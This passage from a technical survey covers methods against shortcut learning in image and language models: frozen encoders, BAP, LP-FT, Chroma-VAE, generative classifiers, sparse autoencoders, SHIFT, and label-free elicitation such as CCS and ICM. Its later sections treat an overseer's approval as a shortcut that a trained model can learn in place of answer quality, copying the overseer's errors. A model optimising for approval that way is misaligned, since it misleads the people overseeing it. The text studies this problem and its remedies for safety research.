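When the shortcut predicts every training label, a supervised encoder can fit the labels without learning the core feature, and the self-supervised encoders do better on all four datasets. On FMoW their lead is only about a point, and the autoencoders do worse than the supervised encoder. On the original FMoW, supervised training works better. Self-supervised encoders also did much worse than supervised ones in some of Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, but those training sets contained exceptions to the shortcut,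 from which a supervised encoder could learn the core feature.

The encoders trained without labels were useful only with a suitable last layer. When Shi and colleagues also fitted last layers on the biased data, accuracy fell to about 51% on the photographs for all three types of encoder, and to 33% on the shapes, both roughly the level of guessing. The self-supervised encoders had learned the core feature, but the last layer fitted on biased data did not use it.

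The team also reports that encoders trained without labels lose less accuracy when conditions change. On FMoW, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for self-supervised encoders and 37.7 for supervised ones. But these figures imply that the self-supervised encoders started at about 39% under familiar conditions and the supervised ones at 73%. A model with less accuracy to lose will look more stable, and the supervised encoders were still more accurate after the drop.

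### Backgrounds in large pretrained encoders

Shi and colleagues trained their encoders from scratch, but in practice people usually freeze an encoder already trained on a huge dataset. CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 are popular choices, both trained to match images with their captions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested both on Waterbirds, with the usual 95% match between bird and background and with a 100% match. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

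| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions of the classes, no training | 51.3 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Frozen encoder, last layer fitted on biased data | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 72.6 | 23.8 | 70.3 | 19.4 |
| DFR | 91.3 | – | 92.2 | – |
| Ordinary training on birds with random backgrounds | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
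| BAP, last layer fitted on biased data | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

A frozen encoder doesn't protect against the shortcut if the last layer is trained on biased data. When the shortcut matched the label perfectly, CLIP did far worse with a trained last layer than when it classified from text descriptions without training. The DFR cells are empty because DFR refits the last layer on balanced groups, which requires examples where the shortcut and label disagree, and there were none.

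BAP, the method that Zaazou and Thomas propose, changes the encoder before anyone uses it for a task. It relies on the observation that these encoders represent a scene roughly as the sum of an object and a background. To measure this, the pair took 300,000 composite images and computed a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

$$S = \cos\big(z_{\text{scene}},\; z_{\text{object}} + z_{\text{background}}\big)$$

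Each $z$ is the encoder's feature vector, scaled to length one, for the whole scene, the object alone or the background alone. Among encoders of the same basic design, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for the self-supervised DINOv2.

These scores are hard to compare across encoders. Zaazou and Thomas mention that natural images occupy a narrow cone of the feature space in vision-language models, and this alone raises $S$. If any two unrelated images had a cosine similarity of 0.7, the score would be 0.76 without any real additivity.

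The method has two phases:

1. Cut out an object, paste it onto many random backgrounds, and average the frozen encoder's features over these composites. The varying parts of the backgrounds largely cancel, which leaves an "anchor" for that object.
2. Train a copy of the encoder to give the object features close to its anchor on any background.

The training needs outlines of the objects, but its loss uses no class labels. The user needs labels only to fit a last layer on the new encoder after freezing it. Replacing the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, still gave 90.2% on a synthetic test but 11.7% on a task with real images. The anchors therefore evidently preserve useful structure from pretraining.

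The Waterbirds result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Zaazou and Thomas made their training composites from the same bird and scenery collections that Sagawa and colleagues used to build the benchmark. Their tests on ordinary photographs are therefore more persuasive. In two bird-identification tasks with a perfect shortcut, BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original encoders. It raised CLIP's accuracy on cars and trucks by 30 points, even though the composites contained no trucks. With outlines for only 50 objects, BAP nearly matched its full results on Waterbirds.

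To use BAP, the user has to know that the background is the problem. BAP also weakens the encoder's ability to recognise backgrounds, which other tasks may need. It can't help on CelebA, because hair colour and gender are properties of the same person.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) found that deleting the background directions from a frozen encoder's features was not straightforward on Waterbirds. Even with full knowledge of the background shortcut, it was hard to remove because the encoders entangle the background with the bird, the core feature. This entanglement is compatible with additivity, since two parts of a sum can point in similar directions. If the bird lies along (1, 0) and the background along (0.8, 0.6), deleting the background direction also removes 64% of the bird's variance.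 Darbinyan and colleagues instead trained a linear autoencoder that separates core, shortcut and other features. Removing the shortcut from its output significantly improved worst-group accuracy.

An encoder's training method also affects how much a classifier built on it uses an object's surroundings. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) deleted one image patch at a time and compared the effects of deleting patches inside and outside the box around the object. Networks with the same design but different training methods differed substantially in how much they used the surroundings.

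### Fitting the last layer before fine-tuning

A frozen encoder can't learn anything new about the task. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that frozen encoders did better than fine-tuned ones under changed conditions but slightly worse under familiar ones. They proposed a compromise, known as LP-FT, that fits the last layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network.

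Their explanation is that a badly fitted last layer distorts the encoder. A small linear example shows how. Suppose that the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and that the pretrained encoder already computes it as its single feature:

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2), \qquad b_1=b_2=1$$

Only the last-layer weight $v$ remains to be learned, but $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. If full fine-tuning starts from $v=0$, gradient flow changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=1$. It keeps $v^2-b_1^2$ constant, so training ends with $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. Meanwhile, $b_2$ stays at 1 because no training example involves it. The model then fits the training data exactly but gives $x_2$ only 79% of its proper weight. Fitting the last layer first gives $v=1$ and zero error, so fine-tuning afterward changes nothing.

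Later studies support the claim that LP-FT changes the features less than full fine-tuning does. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports this for language models. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports it for a setting where many users each adapt a shared model to their own data. In that study, full fine-tuning severely distorted the features and greatly reduced accuracy on the other users' data.

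LP-FT can do much worse than a permanently frozen encoder, however, when many labels are wrong. *Label Noise* (2024) compared the two on versions of the CIFAR datasets with human labelling errors. With a small DINOv2 encoder and clean labels for ten classes, LP-FT reached 98.2% accuracy and the frozen encoder 96.1%. With the noisiest labels, LP-FT fell to 67.4% and the frozen encoder to 91.1%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled CIFAR images showed the same pattern.

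This resembles the results of Ye and colleagues on Waterbirds, where the unmodified ImageNet encoder did better than ERM once enough labels were wrong. The CIFAR labels are better evidence about realistic mistakes than flipped labels, although the comparison involves no particular shortcut. LP-FT starts from a good last layer, but its second step still lets the labels change every feature, whereas freeze-then-train keeps a copy of some features that the labels can't change.

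### Steering the shortcut into part of a generative model

Instead of keeping misleading labels away from the features, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, use the labels to find the shortcut. They start with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code $z$ and reconstructs the image from it. They split the code into $z_1$ and $z_2$. Reconstruction uses both parts, but a classifier attached to the model sees only $z_1$. The first stage minimises

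$$-\text{ELBO}(x) + \lambda\,\text{CE}\big(y,\,C(\mu_1(x))\big)$$

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image, and it is high when the model reconstructs the image well from a compact code. CE is the classification loss, $C$ is the classifier, $\mu_1(x)$ is the average value of $z_1$ for the image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the ELBO and CE. If the shortcut is simple and strongly predictive, it tends to fill a small $z_1$, and everything else needed for reconstruction goes into $z_2$. The second stage freezes the encoder, discards the first classifier and trains a new one on $z_2$ with the same labels.

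The team tested this on a version of coloured MNIST in which the digit matches the label 75% of the time. The colour matches it 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test set, so in Ye and colleagues' terms the core noise is larger than the shortcut noise in training. ERM scored 17.8%, JTT 63.8% and Chroma-VAE 72.4%, which is close to the 75% that a classifier using only the digit could reach. Chroma-VAE needed no balanced data or group labels, while freeze-then-train needs data in which the shortcut correlation no longer holds.

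A classifier fitted to the whole code of a VAE trained without labels scored only 11.4%. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a generative model alone isn't enough to avoid shortcuts. That is true of the VAE and classifier together, but the experiment doesn't show that the code lacked information about the digit. Colour was the better predictor in the classifier's training data, so the classifier would have favoured colour even if the code had recorded the digit perfectly.

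The Chroma-VAE paper removed the two small groups from CelebA so that gender matched hair colour in every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 29.4% with ERM to 54.4% with Chroma-VAE. On digits joined to pictures of clothing, also perfectly matched, it rose from below 1% to 73.8%. JTT did about as badly as ERM because it relies on finding examples that break the match, and such data contain none. A perfect match makes the task easier for Chroma-VAE, because the classifier can then fit the labels using only the shortcut in $z_1$.

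The method depends on the size of $z_1$. If $z_1$ is too large, it also absorbs the core feature, leaving little in $z_2$ for classification. The team could often choose the size by looking at images reconstructed from each part. The VAE also has to model the images well, which is difficult for medical scans. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues say the backgrounds in Waterbirds are also difficult, because a landscape contains too much information to fit into a small part of the code.

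### Classifying with the generative model itself

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, don't use a separate classifier at all. Their model learns $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of images within each class, and then finds the class that best explains a new image. For images they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise that someone has added to a picture. The prediction is the class for which it does so most accurately:

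$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ added at strength $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise given the class $y$. For text, they put a class marker before the first word and choose the class that makes the text most probable. Training therefore uses labels from the start, but the model has to model the whole input. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once the shortcut fits most labels, whereas the generative loss still falls if the model describes the bird better.

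The team trained every model from scratch and chose all settings without group labels. The last column of the table gives worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it gives accuracy on data from a new hospital.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with balanced classes | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 31.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
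| FMoW | 27.5 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier's gain on Waterbirds is very large, and larger ResNets didn't close the gap. On CelebA, balancing the classes does almost as well. Li and colleagues label the class-balancing results DFR, but without group labels the method can't balance the shortcut, so the results are weak evidence of how DFR would compare. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and refitted it on balanced groups. The generative classifier does much better than that model on Waterbirds (79.4% to 53.9%) but much worse on CelebA (69.4% to 85.0%).

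On CivilComments, the gain came with a drop in ordinary accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. Diffusion classifiers are also very slow because they run the network many times for each possible class, and the team says they currently require too much computation to be practical.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a label-free objective helps an ordinary classifier. They trained a text model to predict the words and then the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a model that predicted only the label and 61.4% for a generative classifier of the same size. Modelling the text did not raise worst-group accuracy by itself, though here too the part that predicts the label learned from biased data.

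The results seem to conflict with those of Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested on CelebA with an added blue patch as the shortcut. They report that class-conditional generative classifiers avoided the shortcut no better than the other generative models they tested. Part of the reason may be that their generative model was weaker, since Li and colleagues link the renewed interest in such classifiers to recent progress in generative modelling.

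Even a perfect generative classifier can follow a shortcut if the core feature is noisy enough. In the coloured MNIST test, the digit favours its class by odds of 3 to 1 and the colour by 9 to 1, so such a classifier would follow the colour whenever the two disagree. On Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, so a perfect generative classifier would follow the bird.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence in a simple model. The core feature is the label (±1) plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the shortcut is ±$B$, with the correct sign 90% of the time. They used linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that treats each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and has weights

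$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})$$

where $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the class averages. With unlimited data, the core feature contributes about $2/\sigma^2$ to the score of a typical example and the shortcut about 4.4, whatever its size $B$. Dividing by the covariance cancels the size, much as whitening does. At $\sigma=0.15$ the core contribution is 89, and the classifier gets nearly all exceptions right. At $\sigma=0.6$ it is only 5.6, and accuracy on exceptions falls to about 63%. In the team's simulations with limited data, the generative classifier was better than logistic regression at the lower noise level and worse at the higher one.

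Generative classifiers thus help most when the core feature is the more reliable predictor. Freeze-then-train is designed for the opposite case.

### Unfamiliar inputs and biased labels

Most of these methods benefit from a good pretrained encoder. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pretraining helps a model handle inputs unlike any in the training data but doesn't correct biases within that data.

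Their theory concerns logistic regression on inputs that lie in a subspace $W$ of the input space. If gradient descent starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, it ends at

$$\hat{w}=w^*+\text{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}$$

The training data alone determine $w^*$, which lies inside $W$. The pretrained starting weights matter only in directions that never vary in training, such as $x_2$ in the distortion example above, which was always zero. A shortcut that varies in training lies inside $W$, so the training data determine how much weight it gets.

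To test this on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured "effective robustness", which is how far a model's accuracy under new conditions exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict, given the trend among models trained from scratch. They made four altered versions of ImageNet. Two needed no extrapolation. One of these had a colour tint that matched the class in half of the training images, and the other changed how common each class was. The remaining two did require extrapolation, one to an unfamiliar tint at test time and the other to upside-down images. Fine-tuned pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to the new kinds of image, but almost none to the biases in the first two versions. LP-FT did no better than full fine-tuning on those biases.

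They found a similar pattern in existing datasets. Pretraining helped much more on sketches and artworks that looked unlike ImageNet photographs than on those that could have passed for them. However, only 162 of about 50,900 sketches could have passed for ImageNet photographs, so that estimate is rough.

Pretraining and balanced data can complement each other. On FMoW, fine-tuning CLIP and refitting with DFR corrected largely different mistakes, and combining them was the most effective way to improve robustness. On CelebA, CLIP fine-tuned on only 64 images, half of them photographs of women and half copies with the hair colour changed, was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the whole biased dataset. It also worked on men, although none of the 64 images showed a man.

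Waterbirds looks like a counterexample, because ERM's worst-group accuracy there was 32.2% from scratch in Li and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% with ImageNet pretraining in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. Part of that gain accompanies higher overall accuracy, and effective robustness would discount that part. Waterbirds also has so few exceptions that they are almost unfamiliar inputs. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues raised the match between tint and class to 90%, pretraining likewise began to help, perhaps by making better use of the rare exceptions. On CelebA, which has many more exceptions, ERM scored 50.5% from scratch and 46.9% with pretraining, much as their rule implies.

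Their main experiments fine-tuned the whole network, but the theorem also applies to a last layer trained on a frozen encoder, because that layer is a logistic regression with the encoder's features as inputs. If the training data contain exceptions, the data determine how the last layer weights the core feature and the shortcut. They acknowledge that frozen encoders are often more robust, though usually less accurate under familiar conditions.

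If there are no exceptions, the encoder has more influence. Suppose that it represents the core feature as ±$a$ and the shortcut as ±$b$, and that the two always agree in training. A last layer that starts from zero gets weights proportional to $(a,b)$. For an exception, where the signs disagree, the core feature's side of the score is proportional to

$$a^2-b^2$$

The classifier gets exceptions right only if the encoder represents the core feature more strongly than the shortcut. Zaazou and Thomas's results fit this account. When the background matched the label perfectly in training, a last layer trained on CLIP features got most of the worst group wrong. BAP, which weakens the background in the features, raised accuracy above 90%. A frozen encoder can therefore avoid the bias if it hardly represents the shortcut. Otherwise the last layer needs balanced data, which freeze-then-train uses.

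Another option, suggested by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is to combine the fine-tuned model with one that uses only text descriptions and was not trained on the biased labels. Zaazou and Thomas tested a method that averages the weights of two such models. With CLIP on Waterbirds, where the background matched the label in 95% of training images, it scored 67.0%, below LP-FT's 72.6%. On a gender recognition task where the background matched the label in every training image, it scored 32.7% and LP-FT scored 4.9%. The text-only model scored 48.3% on that task, so averaging it with the biased fine-tuned model lowered its score.

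## Learning features without labels first in language models

People often train language models on judgements of the models' answers, and those judgements can be wrong. The core feature is whether an answer is good, and the shortcut is whether the overseer (the person or model supplying the labels) would approve of it. This shortcut predicts the label perfectly, because the overseer's approval is the label. In the linear model of Ye and colleagues, the shortcut noise would be zero, so ERM with unlimited data would put no weight on the core feature. Last-layer retraining needs correct labels, so it can't fix this if nobody can recognise the overseer's mistakes.

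### Training on task text before weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using a small language model as the overseer of a larger one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels. The models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the weakest overseers were at about the level of GPT-2. The team measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

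$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{overseer}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{overseer}}$$

Here the student is the large model trained on the overseer's labels, and the ceiling is the same model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the overseer scores 60%, the student scores 62% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10%. A student that copied all the overseer's errors would have a PGR of zero.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of several chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of it.

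For reward modelling, the team tried adding a stage without labels. They first trained the large model to predict the text of the requests and all the candidate responses, including the ones people had ranked worst, without using the rankings. Then they trained it on the overseer's labels as before. They wanted the model to represent the quality of a response more prominently. Earlier work had found that a language model trained on the text of online reviews comes to represent their sentiment prominently.

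This generative fine-tuning raised the PGR by about 10–20%, apparently in percentage points. It also helps a model trained on correct labels, so the team applied it to the ceiling model too for a fair comparison. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the PGR reached about 30–40%. But they needed correct labels to find that moment, so this early stopping isn't a usable method.

Burns and colleagues point out that some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models. The student could then have learned what good responses look like from text that a real overseer might be unable to provide. They suggest collecting responses only from weaker models but did not test this. They also tested the extra stage on only one task, with OpenAI's own data.

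Unlike freeze-then-train, this method freezes nothing, so the second stage can change every feature that the first one strengthened. The student can still learn the overseer's errors. In ordinary training on labels from a much weaker overseer, the student's true accuracy often peaked and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Keeping a frozen copy of the features might limit this, but the team didn't try it. Their preliminary trials of related methods, such as fine-tuning only some layers, gave no strong results.

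Training on flawed labels can still improve the features. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier fitted with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally. After the team fine-tuned the model on the overseer's labels, such a classifier averaged 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result with biased images. In both cases, though, the new last layer needs labels that an unreliable overseer can't supply.

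*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) includes generative fine-tuning as a step in a larger procedure, but independent tests of the gain seem to be scarce. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a related case in which the weak model's training data contain a shortcut. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of the minority group in the weak model's training data and $\eta_u$ its share in the examples that the weak model labels for the student. If the shares are equal and there are enough labels, the student always improves on the weak model. The improvement shrinks as $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ grows and may disappear.

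Balancing only the student's examples can reduce the improvement, presumably because the weak model mislabels many of the added examples. Balancing helps when the labels are correct, as in DFR. When the student fails to improve, Liu and colleagues retrain it on the examples it predicts most confidently.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a closer counterpart to the frozen features in freeze-then-train. It learns a dictionary of features from a language model's activations, without labels. The SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

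$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

The directions $v_i$ form the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this text, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part that the SAE does not reconstruct. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the $f_i$. The penalty keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero for any given text.

PCA can find at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions, but an SAE can find many more. Since only a few features are active at once, people can often recognise what each one responds to, such as mentions of living rooms. Once the dictionary is fixed, a supervised classifier can take the $f_i$ as its inputs. Researchers can also use the dictionary to edit a classifier that takes the activations as input.

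### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs for editing. Their classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. With no exceptions in the data, DFR and reweighting could not help. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

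1. Train a classifier on the biased labels. Theirs was a linear classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model.
2. For each SAE feature, estimate how much the classification loss would change if the feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
3. Inspect the texts in which each of these features is most active and the words whose probability it changes most, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
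4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. Optionally, train the edited classifier again on the same biased labels.

The second step found 67 features, and the team judged 55 of them irrelevant, some because they promoted language associated with women. Since the test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, a gender accuracy near 50% means the classifier's predictions are almost unrelated to gender.

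| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining on biased labels | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Deleting 55 SAE features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Deleting 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

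Retraining on the biased labels helped because the classifier could no longer rely much on gender. BAP, which weakens the background in an image encoder, works for a similar reason. Deleting individual neurons worked much less well, even when the team used balanced labels to choose which ones to delete. The team tried to judge neurons by eye but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

Marks and colleagues connect the method to human oversight. In some training data, the overseer's approval and the desired behaviour may predict the labels equally well. If people could recognise the features that represent approval, they could delete them without better labels.

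The experiment is an easier case than that. Although SHIFT doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, the researchers who judged the features had built the dataset and knew that the shortcut was gender. A feature for references to women is also easy to spot, while a feature for "a hurried reader would accept this" might not be. The SAEs also failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and this part remained uninterpretable and could carry a shortcut.

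### Classifying with SAE features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features as inputs to a classifier on 113 two-class datasets. The activations came mainly from Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression on the features whose average strength differed most between the classes, usually 16 or 128 features. They compared this with methods that used the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and regression on principal components.

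For each dataset, the team picked the method with the best validation score, so that test scores could not influence the choice. They then checked whether including SAE classifiers among the candidates improved the test score. With ample, balanced data, they ended up picking an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE features also did not help on average when data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

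To test the effect of label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels and tested on correct ones. An SAE classifier with 128 features had no meaningful advantage over logistic regression on raw activations at any noise level. This suggests that the SAE's dictionary added nothing useful to the raw activations. It isn't evidence against label-free features in general, because the raw activations also came from a frozen model that had not trained on the task's labels.

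The noisy labels probably had little effect on which SAE features were chosen. If the classes are equal in size, flipping a random fraction $q$ of the labels multiplies every feature's expected difference between the classes by $1-2q$, so the ranking stays the same apart from sampling error. An overseer's systematic mistakes could change the ranking.

The results on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, are more encouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. Logistic regression on raw activations, the 128-feature classifier and a single SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text all matched the vote about equally often. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single feature matched the vote most often and logistic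 regression least often.

Limiting the classifier to one feature learned without labels evidently made it less likely to repeat label errors. Since overall accuracy was about the same, the feature must have been less accurate where the labels were right. The models' votes are also an imperfect standard. In addition, the team studied this feature because they had already noticed that it disagreed with doubtful labels.

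SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression in tests on eight tasks with altered inputs, such as prompts in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) The feature's AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

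They also tried a version of SHIFT's deletion step on three tasks, in which a language model ranked eight features by relevance. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the drop when conditions changed, so shortcuts were probably not the main problem. SHIFT may therefore still be useful for removing a shortcut that people can recognise, even if SAE features are no more robust in general.

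Two papers from 2026 look at why SAE features transfer poorly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds that both SAEs and linear classifiers can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, suppose a model with two dimensions represents concept A as (0.7, 0.7), B as (1, 0) and C as (0, 1). A linear classifier can distinguish A from B and from C. But a text with both B and C has the activation (1, 1), and a text with none of the concepts has (0, 0). A lies on the line between them, so no linear classifier can accept A and reject both. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of active features separately for each input, recovered concepts that the SAEs missed.

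*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) introduces a new way to train SAEs that substantially improved classification under changed conditions, but classifiers on raw activations were still better.

### When the most prominent feature isn't knowledge

SHIFT relies on people to choose among the features, and SAE classifiers rely on labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and three co-authors proposed in an earlier paper, uses neither to find what a language model knows. It appends "Yes" and then "No" to each question, which gives two texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$. After subtracting the average activation for each answer, it fits a linear classifier $p$ on the activations by minimising

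$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when one of the probabilities is zero, which rules out answering 50% every time. The hope was that few features besides knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve zero loss. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the rest, and set $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. The probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The theorem doesn't establish that a linear classifier can compute every such property or that training would find it. But the loss doesn't favor knowledge over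 other properties, so the result depends on which feature is easiest to find.

To test this, the team added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. PCA and $k$-means clustering then sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. The accuracy of CCS also fell to chance, and in many of its 50 runs it identified the added word perfectly.

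In a more realistic version, the prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The label-free methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Her opinion fits the CCS loss because she agrees with exactly one of the two answers, just as exactly one of them is correct. The team notes that the methods may only have detected whether the answer repeated Alice's word, which would not require representing her beliefs.

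In a third experiment, example answers in the prompt showed that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies, but the prompt didn't state her answer to the final question. Nearly half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answer on texts about companies. PCA and $k$-means mostly still gave the right answer.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer. In image encoders with feature suppression, by contrast, the core feature may be missing altogether. Because the right answer is present, the problem is less serious for freeze-then-train, which keeps hundreds of principal components and later uses labelled data to choose among them, than for the label-free methods here, which have to identify the right feature without labels. If the overseer is unreliable, later labels might not help, because they could also reflect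 the overseer's opinion.

### Attempts to solve the salience problem

One reply, from Burns in 2022, is that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be consistent in the same way.

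Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a good set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the language model can predict each label from all the others, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked true. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly labels or relabels an example, fixes any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on the labels.

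ICM performed as well as training on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. It guessed bloggers' gender from their posts with 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. Label-free methods can therefore work very well when the wanted concept is salient to the model. But when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the task description suggested that the sun mattered, and the model had no reason to connect it with quality.

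In the poems, the wanted concept isn't salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) examined cases where an unwanted concept is more salient. They added agreement with a character, extra punctuation or a change of tense to mathematical solutions, and used political statements that a model could sort by truth or by political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about truth. They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, including a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, and none was reliable. For the fully label-free classifiers, they used correct labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", so performance without any labels could be worse.

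They also tested unbalanced data, such as computer commands of which 99% are safe. A property that divides the examples evenly has about 25 times the variance of one that holds for 1% of them, so PCA is much less likely to find rare failures, which are often what an overseer cares about most.

According to Canavan and colleagues, Laurito and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2024, which groups similar activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. In the banana experiment, this would remove the average difference between the "Banana" and "Shed" texts if the clusters matched the added words.

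Canavan and colleagues tried two other remedies. One combines the predictions of several label-free classifiers in case one of them has found the right concept. The other uses unlabelled hard examples to find salient concepts and labelled easy examples to exclude the irrelevant concepts, much as freeze-then-train uses its final labelled set. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. Easy examples can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut gives wrong answers on them, and copying the overseer rarely gives wrong answers on easy examples because the overseer gets them right.
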